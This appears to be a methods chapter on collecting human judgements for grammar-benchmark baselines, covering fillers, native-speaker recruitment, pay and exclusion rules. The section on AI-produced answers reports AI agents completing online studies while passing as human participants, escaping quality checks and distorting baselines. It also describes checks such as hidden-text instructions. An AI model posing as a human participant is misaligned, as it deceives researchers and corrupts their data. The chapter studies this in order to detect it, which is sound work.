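Each contrast needs several versions with different words, or the result may reflect the particular words instead of the contrast. Pieper and colleagues set the minimum at six versions per condition, where a condition is one of the sentence types being compared. In forced choice, the two conditions of a contrast appear together, so six versions make six trials. Schütze and Sprouse prefer eight or more, while Pieper and colleagues report Goodall's view that a questionnaire often has room for only four or five. These figures are for experiments that test a type of sentence. A benchmark baseline also has to represent a large pool of pairs, and the sampling calculation above supports using many more than six.

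Pieper and colleagues also ask for at least two fillers per test trial. Goodall (2021), in *Sentence Acceptability Experiments*, treats well-designed fillers as standard in such studies. Pieper and colleagues cite Goodall for a ratio of one to one and object that every second trial would then be a test trial, which participants would notice.

If no two test trials may be adjacent, 20 fillers leave 21 places for test trials (before, between and after the fillers). Twenty test trials fill all but one of those places, so only 21 patterns of test and filler trials are possible, all of them nearly strict alternation. With 40 fillers, there are 41 places and about 269 billion patterns. The researcher still has to impose the rule, because randomly shuffling 20 test trials and 40 fillers puts an average of about six test trials directly after another test trial.

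The case for one filler per test trial is mostly about cost. Pieper and colleagues put the upper limit for a questionnaire at about 100 trials, to avoid fatigue and boredom. Suppose a researcher wants 20 judges for each of 335 pairs, or 6,700 judgements:

| Fillers per test trial | Test trials in a 100-trial questionnaire | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 33 | 203 |
| One | 50 | 134 |
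| None | 100 | 67 |

The limit of 100 may be too high for forced choice. Pieper and colleagues take it from Sprouse and colleagues, who preferred to keep their questionnaires to about 100 sentences, which make only 50 forced-choice pairs.

One filler per test trial is probably enough when the test trials come from several unrelated paradigms, because neighbouring test trials then rarely share a contrast. The argument for two fillers per test trial is much stronger when a questionnaire covers only one or two contrasts.

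### A questionnaire with 60 trials

Suppose a researcher wants to check two paradigms, one of which is agreement across an intervening noun. If each participant judges ten pairs from each paradigm, the researcher needs 40 fillers to go with the 20 test pairs.

| Kind of trial | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs, first paradigm | 10 | Trials 7 to 60 |
| Test pairs, second paradigm | 10 | Trials 7 to 60 |
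| Calibration trials | 6 | Trials 1 to 6 |
| Ordinary fillers | 10 | Trials 7 to 60 |
| Pseudo-fillers | 8 | Trials 7 to 60 |
| Unrelated control items | 4 | Trials 7 to 60 |
| Related control items | 4 | Trials 7 to 60 |
| Attention items | 8 | Trials 7 to 60 |

Pieper and colleagues recommend at least eight control or attention items in a forced-choice questionnaire, because with fewer, a participant who guesses can pass too easily and a careful one can fail over a single mistake. This plan has eight of each, so the researcher can assess the two kinds separately. The items should be spread over the whole questionnaire, since even a diligent participant's attention varies.

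The calibration trials come first, so they don't separate the test pairs. The remaining 34 fillers leave 35 places for the 20 test pairs, so the software can keep the pairs apart without producing a regular pattern. The better sentence appears on top in half of the trials of each kind.

Sixty trials would take around 19 minutes at the pace of the Urdu participants, who took about an hour for 190 pairs. The researcher can make five lists with different test pairs and the same fillers. With 20 people per list, each of the 50 pairs from each paradigm would get 20 judgements. The 100 participants would produce 2,000 usable judgements and another 4,000 on fillers.

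### Benchmark studies with hardly any fillers

For *ZhoBLiMP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 native speakers of Chinese and divided the sampled pairs into ten lists of about 65. They added two catch trials (control items) to each list. They report that the speakers agreed with the labels 94.6% of the time.

They also write that each pair received 25 responses, which doesn't fit the design. Ten lists of 65 contain about 650 pairs, and fifty speakers judging 65 pairs each give about 3,250 judgements, or five per pair. Since the sample had five pairs per paradigm, 25 is the number of responses per paradigm, which the paper probably reported as the number per pair by mistake. Popa and colleagues, citing the 2026 version of the Chinese paper, likewise give five judgements for each of five pairs.

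The slip matters for single pairs and paradigms but hardly affects the 94.6%, which is based on thousands of judgements either way. If each judge again has a 90% chance of siding with the label, a majority of five will reject about 6 of 650 good pairs by chance, while a majority of 25 would almost never reject one. A paradigm's 25 responses come from only five pairs, so one faulty pair can lower its score by as much as 20 percentage points. A low score may therefore mean that the contrast is doubtful or merely that the sample included one bad pair.

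Two catch trials are also very few. Somebody who clicks at random passes both a quarter of the time.

Other benchmark studies are similar, though they differ widely in length:

| Study | Pairs per participant | Judges per pair | Practice or catch trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Chinese | about 65 | 5 | 2 catch trials |
| Popa and colleagues, Romanian | 100 to 120 | 50 to 56 | 2 practice trials |
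| *UrBLiMP*, Urdu | about 190 | at least 3 | at least 20 training pairs |
| *QFrBLiMP*, Quebec French | 1,761 | 12 | 15 practice pairs |

### Can other paradigms serve as fillers?

A benchmark author can reply that the questionnaire is already full of fillers, because pairs about agreement act as fillers for pairs about negation, and vice versa. Mixing pairs this way hides the contrast well. In the Urdu study, which shuffled its paradigms together, about one trial in 19 came from any given paradigm. In the questionnaire worked out above, one trial in six does.

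Even with the other paradigms mixed in, participants can notice that nearly every trial contains exactly one flawed sentence. After twenty trials, a participant may have stopped asking which sentence sounds more natural and started looking for the mistake. This is quick because the sentences differ in only a word or two, so the participant can find the difference and decide which version breaks a rule. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* put the difference in bold to make the decision easier. That saves time, but it also encourages people to compare the bold words instead of reading both sentences.

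When participants look for mistakes, their votes can hide the wrong labels that a label check should expose. Say a benchmark labels "There are two cars outside" acceptable and "There's two cars outside" unacceptable. Many English speakers say the second all the time, and a participant who judged by ear might find both fine. A participant who assumes that one must be wrong will remember a rule from school and choose the first, and that vote will support the label.

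It also makes the comparison with a model less fair, because people can learn during the test that every pair contains an error. A model can't learn this in the usual test, where its probabilities for one pair don't depend on earlier pairs.

It is unclear how much this happens in practice. Votes on the 20 Romanian items without an error were lopsided, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that participants could judge naturalness when there was no mistake to find. But Popa and colleagues had picked contrasts in which they expected a strong preference, so we can infer little about pairs where the preference is weak.

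A researcher can remedy this by adding fillers in which both sentences are fine, such as "She gave Tom the keys" and "She gave the keys to Tom". These have no right answer and don't count towards the human baseline. If one trial in six is of this kind, participants who look for a mistake will regularly find none, which gives them some reason to go back to asking which sentence sounds better. A Chinese list of 65 pairs would need 13 of these fillers, compared with 130 if it had two fillers per test trial.

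### Growing tolerance

Repetition can also shift the votes the other way. Pieper and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged ungrammatical or borderline structures more favourably after seeing them repeatedly, and this effect can last for weeks. Unlike general leniency, tolerance for one structure benefits only the worse sentence, so it shrinks the difference the test is meant to measure. Under the bell-curve formula in the last section, if the average difference falls from 1.5 standard deviations to 1, the share choosing the labelled sentence falls from 93% to 84%.

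The risk grows with the number of times a participant sees the same contrast. A participant given a Chinese list may not have seen any contrast twice, while the Urdu participants saw each one about ten times. Extra fillers space out the repetitions, but only dividing the pairs among more lists reduces their number.

Practice at finding errors raises participants' agreement with the labels, and growing tolerance of errors lowers it, so average agreement may stay steady over the questionnaire even when both occur. If each participant sees the pairs in a different random order, each pair comes early for some participants and late for others, and the researcher can compare agreement in the two groups without collecting more data. Rising agreement over the questionnaire would suggest that people are learning the format. Falling agreement on particular paradigms would point to tolerance or fatigue.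 The control items can help to distinguish these, since a tired participant should start missing those as well.

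## Recruiting native speakers online

Sprouse and colleagues recruited their participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs*. Researchers now have to recruit elsewhere, so a new human baseline may differ from an old one simply because different people took part.

### Where participants come from

Pieper and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk had few tools for limiting a job to native speakers, so researchers had to reject unsuitable people afterwards. Prolific, which opened in 2014 for academic studies, lets researchers select people by first language, country of residence and whether they speak only one language, and exclude anyone who took part in their earlier studies. Pieper and colleagues consider it by far the best platform for linguists.

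Prolific's participants also seem to be more careful. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared Mechanical Turk, Prolific, CloudResearch, the survey company Qualtrics and a pool of undergraduates. People on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the others to pass attention checks, follow instructions and work slowly enough to have read the questions.

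The price per usable participant matters more than the price per participant recruited. OConnel et al. (2025), in *Caution when Crowdsourcing*, judged that only 9.89% of their Mechanical Turk participants produced high-quality data, compared with 43.34% on Prolific. At those rates, a researcher would need to pay about ten people on Mechanical Turk, or two or three on Prolific, to get one participant with high-quality data.

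Some of this research comes from interested parties. OConnel et al. note that Prolific funded two earlier comparisons that favoured it, and that CloudResearch sponsored a reply that favoured CloudResearch. The largest recent comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms; Gordon works for Prolific. It found that platforms with their own panels gave better data than marketplaces that pass on other suppliers' participants, and cost less once poor respondents were excluded. Still, several teams have ranked Prolific above Mechanical Turk, and that result seems reliable. None of these studies tested acceptability judgements, so they can show that a platform's participants are careful but not that they are native speakers.

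Students are easy to find, and a researcher can meet them in person. But they are mostly young and well educated, and linguistics students may recognize textbook contrasts. In *Hot Topics Surrounding Acceptability Judgement Tasks*, Häussler and Juzek describe online participants as only slightly older than students, though not all of them have a degree. Both groups lack older people and people who don't use the internet.

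For some languages, the online pool is also small. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how people react when a chatbot corrects a false statement, recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese on Prolific. The Chinese speakers were the most educated group, and the platform had too few of them to balance the samples. In a grammar study, speakers of one language could agree with the labels more often only because they had more schooling.

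### Establishing who is a native speaker

The simplest way to find out whether participants are native speakers is to ask them. However, advertising for native speakers gives anyone who wants the money a reason to claim to be one. It is better to ask after the task and to tell participants that their answer won't affect their pay.

A platform's language filter also relies on self-report, but participants filled in their profiles before they had heard of the study. They may still have exaggerated, since claiming a widely studied language makes them eligible for more studies. Asking about their native language again within the study exposes some contradictions. A published baseline should state which of these steps the researchers took. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, recruited 480 native speakers of twelve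 languages on Prolific for a comprehension baseline, but they don't explain in their description of the method how they established that participants were native speakers.

Country of residence is a useful filter alongside native language but a poor substitute for it. On its own, it admits immigrants who learned the language as adults and excludes native speakers who moved abroad. *Pushback in a Haystack* required English speakers to live in the United States but had no residence requirement for German or Chinese speakers, which kept the pool larger but admitted people who may rarely use their first language. Recruiting only monolinguals avoids influence from other languages, but it would leave almost nobody for a language like Catalan, because nearly all its adult speakers also know Spanish.

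Because the word "native" is vague, researchers can use a short questionnaire to ask participants where they lived until age 13, which languages their parents spoke at home and which language they use most now. Researchers should write a rule for mixed cases, such as someone who spoke Urdu at home and English at school, before seeing any votes.

A language test measures ability directly instead of relying on self-reports, but proficient non-native speakers will pass it too. A test made of grammar judgements would be circular in the same way as unverified control items, because it would exclude native speakers who disagree with the researcher. Vocabulary questions or a short spoken answer are safer.

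In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting broadly for a baseline study and then inviting only the high-quality participants to the main one. For a grammar benchmark, researchers could include the questionnaire and the test in the first study, pay everyone who takes part, and give no hint about which answers qualify. Participants would then have little reason to lie, since they could only guess which answers might lead to a later invitation.

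A few unsuitable participants do little damage to the overall figure. If a share *q* of the judgements comes from them, then

observed accuracy = (1 − *q*) × native speakers' accuracy + *q* × the others' accuracy

If native speakers score 95%, non-native speakers score 75%, and the non-native share *q* is 5%, the observed baseline is 94%. The baseline drops further on contrasts that learners find especially hard, and a researcher might then attribute the drop to errors in the labels.

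### Whose English, whose Chinese?

Native speakers also differ in which sentences they accept, and a label usually assumes one variety. For example, a benchmark might label "The committee has decided" acceptable and "The committee have decided" unacceptable. That suits American English, but many British speakers use both. In a hypothetical study, 95% of Americans and 55% of Britons might choose the sentence labelled acceptable.

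The pair's support then depends on who signs up. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, opened a survey to Prolific members in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada without quotas. They got 1,779 people from the UK and 601 from the US, although Prolific had about twice as many active members in the US as in the UK. The committee pair would have a support of 0.65 with that mix of Britons and Americans and 0.81 with a mix that matched the active membership, but neither figure describes an actual group of speakers.

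Mechanical Turk's workers were mostly US residents, which happened to suit benchmarks of American English. A researcher who repeats an old Mechanical Turk study on Prolific and filters only for "first language: English" may also recruit speakers of other varieties, so agreement could fall on some paradigms even if both studies were sound.

Looking for dialect groups after collecting the judgments rarely works. As Häussler and Juzek observe, the typical linguistic experiment has too few participants to distinguish group differences from chance differences between individuals. If 20 people judge a pair and five are British, a British vote of 3 to 2 is very weak evidence of what British speakers prefer. The researcher should decide beforehand which variety the labels describe and recruit people who grew up with it. Country is only a rough guide, because many people don't speak their country's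 standard variety at home.

Recruiting only speakers of standard American English raises agreement with the labels. This is legitimate as long as the study presents the result as a baseline for that variety. A model that prefers "The committee have decided" departs from standard American English, but the sentence is acceptable in other varieties, such as British English.

### Pay

Platforms usually pay a fixed price per task, which converts to an hourly rate as follows:

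hourly rate = payment × 60 ÷ median time in minutes

The time estimate used to set pay should come from a pilot, because researchers tend to guess too low. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a survey they expected to take five minutes, or $15 an hour. The participants they did not suspect of using AI took a median of 372 seconds to answer the questions, which lowered the rate to about $12 an hour. *Pushback in a Haystack* paid $4.50 for 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. At $15 an hour, the 19-minute questionnaire planned in the last section would cost $4.75 per person, or $475 for 100 people, before the platform's fee.

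Prolific has a minimum pay rate, which was £5 an hour when Häussler and Juzek wrote, but Mechanical Turk never set one. Pay is an ethical as well as a practical matter. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on Mechanical Turk for full-time work after an illness, like many others who couldn't take ordinary jobs. Kauffman calls the tasks typically underpaid.

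It is less clear that better pay makes participants more careful. Häussler and Juzek cite studies in which the number of uncooperative participants varied with payment, and they suspect that very low pay encourages cheating. But a fixed payment also rewards rushing. Someone who clicks through the 19-minute questionnaire in four minutes earns about $71 an hour, and a higher payment makes that more tempting. Sehgal and colleagues found more use of AI in better-paid studies, even after adjusting for length, though the tasks in those studies may simply have been harder. Fair pay is worthwhile for its own sake, but researchers still need to check the quality of responses.

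### Answers produced by AI

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which large language models (LLMs) can distort a study. In partial mediation, a participant uses a model for some of the work, such as translating the instructions or wording an answer. In full delegation, an AI agent completes the whole study in the browser. Spillover affects participants who use no AI. They may make less effort because they assume everybody else is cheating, or add typing errors to seem human.

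Estimates of how common this is differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT's help with Prolific submissions, December 2022 to February 2026 | 1% of submissions |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected AI use in a survey with written answers, mid-2025 | 8% of participants on Prolific, 83.7% on Mechanical Turk |
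| Gordon and colleagues | Automated respondents | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |

Sehgal and colleagues took the most direct approach, matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with records of 712,930 submissions. About two thirds had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers could not see activity on other AI services, which most participants also used.

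*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports more alarming figures, with between 6% and 41% of participants failing its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The online figures probably include many inattentive humans, since careless people may fail a test at home that they would pass under supervision. For now, about 1% seems a better estimate of the share of AI agents in a carefully recruited Prolific sample, though this could soon be out of date because agents are improving quickly.

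Forced-choice studies have some natural protection against AI use because a native speaker can choose between "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" in a few seconds, which is faster than asking a chatbot. Showing one pair per screen preserves that advantage. This protection doesn't stop participants from handing the whole study to an AI, and it is weaker for people who lied about their first language and find the task hard. People also use AI for more than writing. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, over half of the AI-assisted submissions involved help with choices, ratings or exact answers.

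When participants use AI, a forced-choice study contains hardly any trace of it. Researchers often recognize AI in written answers by the style. Pew Research Center coders, for instance, look for phrases like "As an AI" and an overly formal tone. But a click on the upper sentence looks the same whether a person or an AI made the choice. Prolific's first AI detector, released in May 2025, covers only free-text answers.

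AI votes won't look suspicious either, because a model that consistently picks the sentences labelled acceptable resembles a very careful participant. Evidence discussed below suggests that models match the labels more often than people do. If people match them 90% of the time and a model 98%, then by the formula above, a 1% share of AI judgements raises the baseline by less than 0.1 percentage points, while a 40% share raises it to 93.2%.

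Model-generated judgements distort results more for faulty pairs, where they can make a label that most speakers reject appear to have majority support. Suppose only 40% of speakers choose the labelled sentence in a pair, while a model chooses it 95% of the time. If a fifth of the judgements come from the model, measured support for the labelled sentence rises to 51%.

The usual exclusion rules based on control items and response times, which the next section covers, may increase the proportion of LLM agents in the sample. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that real LLM agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every quality measure in his company's tests. If five of 100 participants are agents and the rules remove 15 careless people but no agents, the agents' share rises from 5% to 5.9%.

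### Checks and what they cost honest people

Approval ratings are a weak filter. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains that academic researchers are normally expected to pay everyone who finishes, so accounts that produce bad data can keep high ratings. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others.

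More specific checks have their own drawbacks:

| Check | What researchers found | Cost to honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | Suspected users on Prolific fell from 4 of 50 to none (Xu and Malkin) | Almost none, though it may make them suspicious of others |
| Asking afterwards whether they did | Nobody on Prolific admitted it (Xu and Malkin) | A few seconds |
| Blocking copy and paste | 29% of Mechanical Turk participants gave useless written answers (Xu and Malkin) | They can't look up a word easily |
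| Instructions in invisible text | 1.6% of participants obeyed them (Rilla and colleagues) | A blind person's screen reader may read them aloud |
| Prolific's check for agents | Caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and flagged none of 124 human ones (Gordon and colleagues) | Little effort, but some risk of a false accusation |

The fall from four to none could be chance. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports the last result, which is impressive, but zero errors in 124 is still compatible with wrongly flagging about 2% of people. Different checks also catch different participants. Of the 16 people who obeyed the invisible text, only two had a low score on reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector.

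False alarms matter most when AI use is rare. If ten of 1,000 participants are AI agents, a test that catches all ten but also flags 2.4% of humans will wrongly flag about 24 people. Researchers should therefore pay flagged participants and report the baseline with and without their responses.

A forced-choice study can also include a question with a written answer, which researchers can check for signs of AI use. Xu and Malkin asked "What's the shape of a red ball?" and found that suspected AI users mostly answered "sphere" or "spherical", while others tended to write "round" or "circle". Plenty of honest people would also write "sphere", so one such answer doesn't prove that someone used AI. For a grammar study, asking for two or three sentences about the participant's day would be more useful, since the answer also shows how well the person writes the language.

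*Pushback in a Haystack* added a check for its Chinese speakers because an earlier study by Rathi and colleagues had reported many Chinese-speaking bots. Each participant had to handwrite a line by the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai and submit an image of it. Only one submission looked AI-generated. Google's SynthID, which detects watermarks in AI-made images, confirmed that it was, and the researchers removed that participant.

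The handwriting check tests both whether a participant is human and whether they are familiar with Chinese writing, which a click can't do. But an image generator without a detectable watermark might get through, and a person who passes can still use a model to answer the remaining questions. The check is also more of a burden on honest participants than the others, because they need pen, paper and a camera and have to give a stranger a sample of their handwriting. Some people who grew up speaking Chinese abroad never learned to write it, and others now only type. A baseline on written sentences doesn't need people who can't read Chinese, but excluding those who read it well and rarely write by hand would shrink a pool that is already small. A short voice recording would keep them, but participants would give up more privacy.

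## Setting exclusion rules

Even a careful recruiter ends up with some people who click through the questionnaire without reading it. Those who click at random match the labels half the time, so if they make up a share *g* of participants and everybody else has accuracy *a*, the last section's formula for unsuitable participants becomes

measured accuracy = (1 − *g*) × *a* + *g* ÷ 2

If 10% of participants click at random or always click the top sentence, a true human accuracy of 95% drops to a measured 90.5%. A model that scores 93% would then seem to do better than people, when it actually does worse.

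Participants who click at random move the support of every pair towards 0.5 but not past it. If they make up 10% of the sample, a support of 0.95 becomes about 0.91 and a support of 0.40 becomes 0.41, so with enough judges the majority preference doesn't change. People who misread the instructions and pick the worse sentence each time do more harm. If they make up 10% of the sample and are otherwise as accurate as everyone else, a support of 0.95 falls to 0.86.

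### How many people are careless?

Published exclusion rates vary because researchers count different groups of participants. For Sprouse's 2011 validation of Mechanical Turk, Häussler and Juzek give a rate of 11% to 16%, depending on whether non-native speakers and people who didn't finish count as uncooperative. The rate in their own rating studies was up to 14.1%. They also cite a rejection rate of about 25% from Schnoebelen and Kuperman (2010), but that includes people rejected for their language background. The tasks in that study also included judging how closely a verb is related in meaning to a phrasal verb, such as "lift" to "lift up".

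Recent studies on Prolific report lower rates. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) removed nine of 115 participants (8%) for failing at least half of eight attention checks. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of subtitle errors, excluded 43 of 250 participants (17%), but only 19 of them (8% of all participants) had failed an attention check. Another 17 had guessed the purpose of the experiment, and a software bug had affected the other seven.

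The failure rate also depends on how hard the checks are. In one experiment in *Hey, guess what* (2026), only eight of 340 people failed. The researchers had informally tested each check beforehand to make sure that anyone paying attention could answer it. A low failure rate may mean that participants were careful or that the checks were easy.

### Choosing a pass mark

The usual way to find careless participants is to count how many control items each one gets right and exclude those below a pass mark. The pass mark should stop people who guess and let through people who read, and the binomial distribution shows how well it does both. If someone has a chance *p* of getting each item right, the chance of getting exactly *k* right out of *N* is

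C(*N*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items are right. The chance of passing is the sum of this over every score from the pass mark up to *N*.

A guesser's probability *p* of getting an item right is 0.5. Half of all guessers therefore pass a one-item check, and 25% pass if they must get two out of two right. Eight items have 256 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One pattern has all eight right and eight patterns have exactly seven right, so a guesser gets seven or more right in 9 of 256 cases, or 3.5%. A guesser gets six out of six right 1.6% of the time.

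A rule that requires a perfect score on eight control items excludes some careful readers. A reader who gets 97% of control items right has a 0.97⁸, or 78%, chance of getting all eight right, so the rule rejects about 22% of such readers. Allowing one mistake adds 8 × 0.03 × 0.97⁷, or 19%, to the chance of passing, and the rule then rejects only about 2%.

The table also includes a third kind of participant, who reads half the trials properly and guesses on the rest. This participant gets about 73.5% of control items right.

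| Pass mark | Guessers who pass | Careful readers who fail | Half-readers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 6% | 54% |
| 6 of 6 | 1.6% | 17% | 16% |
| 7 of 8 | 3.5% | 2% | 33% |
| 8 of 8 | 0.4% | 22% | 9% |
| 12 of 16 | 3.8% | under 0.1% | 58% |
| 14 of 16 | 0.2% | 1% | 16% |

Pieper and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a guesser should have at most a 5% chance of passing. They also think requiring a perfect score is too strict, because even diligent people tire in a long questionnaire. With eight items, only a pass mark of seven meets both conditions, so they recommend it. With 16 items, a pass mark of 12 satisfies the 5% rule, but 14 is better because it excludes far more half-readers and still rejects only one careful reader in 90. Fourteen out of 16 is also better than seven out of eight in every column, which is a good reason to include 16 items if the questionnaire has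 room.

A common mistake is to set the pass mark at 50% because that is the average score from guessing. With eight items, 64% of guessers reach it. Pieper and colleagues suggest estimating how many items a person solved without guessing by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. They reason that every wrong answer must be an unlucky guess, and that for each unlucky guess there is on average one lucky guess. By this estimate, someone with six right and two wrong solved about four of the eight items.

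The share of guessers that an exclusion rule catches also depends on the number of possible answers. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked people whether statements were true, false or undetermined, required at least six correct answers on nine fillers. About 4% of people guessing at random among three answers would pass. In a forced choice between two sentences, about 25% would pass under the same rule.

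All these figures depend on careful readers getting 97% of items right, which a researcher has to check. That rate may hold for control items but not for attention items, whose errors are easy to overlook. If careful readers catch only 90% of those errors, a pass mark of seven out of eight rejects 19% of careful readers. Before setting a pass mark, researchers should therefore include the attention items in the separate test of control items described earlier and measure how often careful readers get them right.

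### Response times

Control items make up a small part of the questionnaire, but the software can time every answer. People who click without reading usually answer individual items too quickly to have read them, but their total time is not necessarily short. Häussler and Juzek describe cheats who switch between several jobs, which adds long pauses to their total time.

This is why they recommend the median response time over the mean. If a participant answers 57 of 60 trials in half a second each and leaves for three minutes during each of the other three, the mean is 9.5 seconds per trial, which looks like careful reading, but the median is half a second.

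The simplest time rule is an absolute cut-off, such as three seconds. It is easy to explain and to fix in advance, but researchers need to know how long the task should take. One study of sentence pairs, described below, rejected any answer given in less than three seconds, while *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025) excluded participants whose median response time was more than three seconds. A cut-off borrowed from another task may therefore be useless. Even within one study, a minimum that suits pairs of twenty words is too strict for "The cats annoy Tim".

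A relative cut-off compares participants with each other. The usual version flags anyone whose median lies two or three standard deviations below the average, and Häussler and Juzek found that two standard deviations misses many uncooperative people. The cheats themselves are to blame, because their very short times lower the average and increase the spread. Ten invented participants have these median times, in seconds:

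0.5, 0.5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9

The mean time is 5.7 and the standard deviation is 3.0, so a cutoff two standard deviations below the mean is negative. No time can fall below that cutoff, so the rule excludes neither clicker.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids the problem. It is the median of the distances between each value and the median of all the values. Here the median is 6.5 seconds and the MAD is 1.5 seconds. A limit of 2.5 MADs below the median is therefore 2.75 seconds, which excludes only the two clickers. The MAD remains reliable as long as fewer than half the values are bad.

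Häussler and Juzek note that there is no established number of MADs for this purpose. Some statistical software multiplies the MAD by about 1.48 to match the standard deviation of a normal distribution. A study that uses a cutoff of "2.5 MADs" should report whether it applied this scaling.

### The recursive method

Pieper and colleagues go further and look for individual trials that were too fast or too slow. A single limit for all trials doesn't work well, they argue, since some people read slowly and some kinds of trial take longer. An attention item with a well-hidden error needs more time than a control item with a glaring one. So they calculate two limits for each trial, one from all the answers of that participant and one from everybody's answers to that kind of item. An answer counts as an intermission (a suspiciously long pause) only if it exceeds both upper limits, and as a rush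 only if it falls below both lower ones:

intermission limit = the larger of
- participant's median + 2.5 × participant's MAD
- item type's median + 2.5 × item type's MAD

rush limit = the smaller of
- participant's median − 1.5 × participant's MAD
- item type's median − 1.5 × item type's MAD

For example, a slow reader whose response times have a median of 12 seconds and a MAD of 2 might answer a control item. Across all participants, response times for control items have a median of 5 seconds and a MAD of 1.5. The upper limits are 17 seconds for the reader and 8.75 for the item, and the larger applies. The lower limits are 9 and 2.75 seconds, and the smaller applies. A 15-second answer is kept because it is slow for a control item but normal for this reader. A 4-second answer is also kept because it is fast for this reader but normal for the item. A 1-second answer is excluded because it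 is below both lower limits.

The method then removes the flagged trials, recalculates all the limits and repeats until no new trials are flagged, because an extreme value can hide a less extreme one. Finally, the researcher excludes anyone with fewer than 90% genuine trials, which means seven or more flagged trials in a 60-trial questionnaire.

The formulas can miss the most blatant cheats. A participant who clicks steadily through the whole questionnaire, with a median of 0.5 seconds and a MAD of 0.1, has an individual lower limit of 0.35 seconds. Because the smaller limit applies, a click after half a second never counts as rushed, however often it is repeated. Pieper and colleagues regard such participants as a minor problem on a well-chosen platform, and the control items would catch nearly all of them. Still, anyone who uses the method should add a simple rule for participants whose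 median is far below everyone else's.

Long pauses are weaker evidence of poor effort than short response times. Pieper and colleagues treat both as signs of poor effort, noting that someone who pauses may be rereading the sentence repeatedly or asking another person. But nobody can read two sentences in half a second, whereas someone who pauses to answer the door may still read the pair properly. It would be reasonable to exclude people only for rushing, and to use pauses as a reason to look more closely at their control items.

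### Warning people while they work

Excluding answers wastes money because the researcher has already paid for them. Häussler and Juzek tried to prevent careless answers instead. Their software showed a pop-up message when a participant repeatedly answered in under 400 milliseconds. The first message was friendly ("Ooopsie, you're going a bit too fast"), and the next warned that the work might not be approved. The proportion of uncooperative participants fell from 11% to 3–4%.

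They chose 400 milliseconds because their shortest sentence had two words, and people need at least about 200 milliseconds to read a word. Most of their sentences were much longer, so the limit was very lenient, and honest participants would rarely have seen the message. If the uncooperative participants all clicked at random and everyone else scored 95% on a forced-choice task, a fall of this size would raise the measured score from about 90% to over 93%, even if no one were excluded.

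Participants warned about their speed can wait a little longer before each click without reading, and a rule based on time would miss them. The control items are therefore needed to check whether warned participants improved. Häussler and Juzek mention that the software could also warn people about wrong answers to control items. In a forced-choice study this seems as unwise as feedback on practice pairs because, unlike a warning about speed, it reveals information about the sentences.

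Most recruitment platforms can't monitor answers in this way, so Häussler and Juzek advise recruiting participants on the platform but running the experiment on a separate website.

### Two sets of rules in practice

For *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models* (2020), Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues collected about 50,000 judgements of 5,000 English sentence pairs such as "Ava gave him something" and "Ava gave something to him". The 1,011 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw both sentences and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. Everyone had to pass a comprehension quiz and two attention checks in which one sentence was scrambled, as in "The man cake of slice ate a". The researchers also excluded every answer given in under three seconds, and any participant who gave more than a quarter of their answers that fast.

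With only two checks, the study had to rely heavily on the quiz and the time limit. The researchers justify the limit by saying that nobody could read the two sentences in three seconds. At 200 milliseconds a word, "Michael transported her the food" and its partner, which have 11 words in total, take at least 2.2 seconds to read, and the longest pairs take over four. Three seconds is reasonable for those sentences. But "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" have only eight words in total, and a practised reader can read both in less than two seconds. On such short pairs, the rule would remove many good answers, mostly from the easiest pairs, where people answer fastest and agree most, which could lower the human baseline.

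Hawkins and colleagues preregistered their procedure and analysis plan, but they don't report how many people the exclusion rules removed, so readers can't tell how much the rules affected the result.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) used rules that look much harsher, since the first experiment excluded 16 of 56 people and the second 22 of 62. Participants learned an invented verb, "blorked", by dragging nouns into the blanks of active sentences such as "The … has always blorked the …". They got feedback until they were right at least 90% of the time. In the test, they had to put the nouns in the right places in passive sentences, which they had never seen with this verb. These sentences were mixed with 50 fillers that used ordinary verbs.

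| Reason for exclusion | First experiment (56 people) | Second experiment (62 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 90% right in the last block of training | 14 | 18 |
| Less than 75% right on the 50 fillers | 1 | 3 |
| No better than chance on active test sentences | 6 | 12 |
| A break of over 15 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| **People excluded in all** | **16** | **22** |

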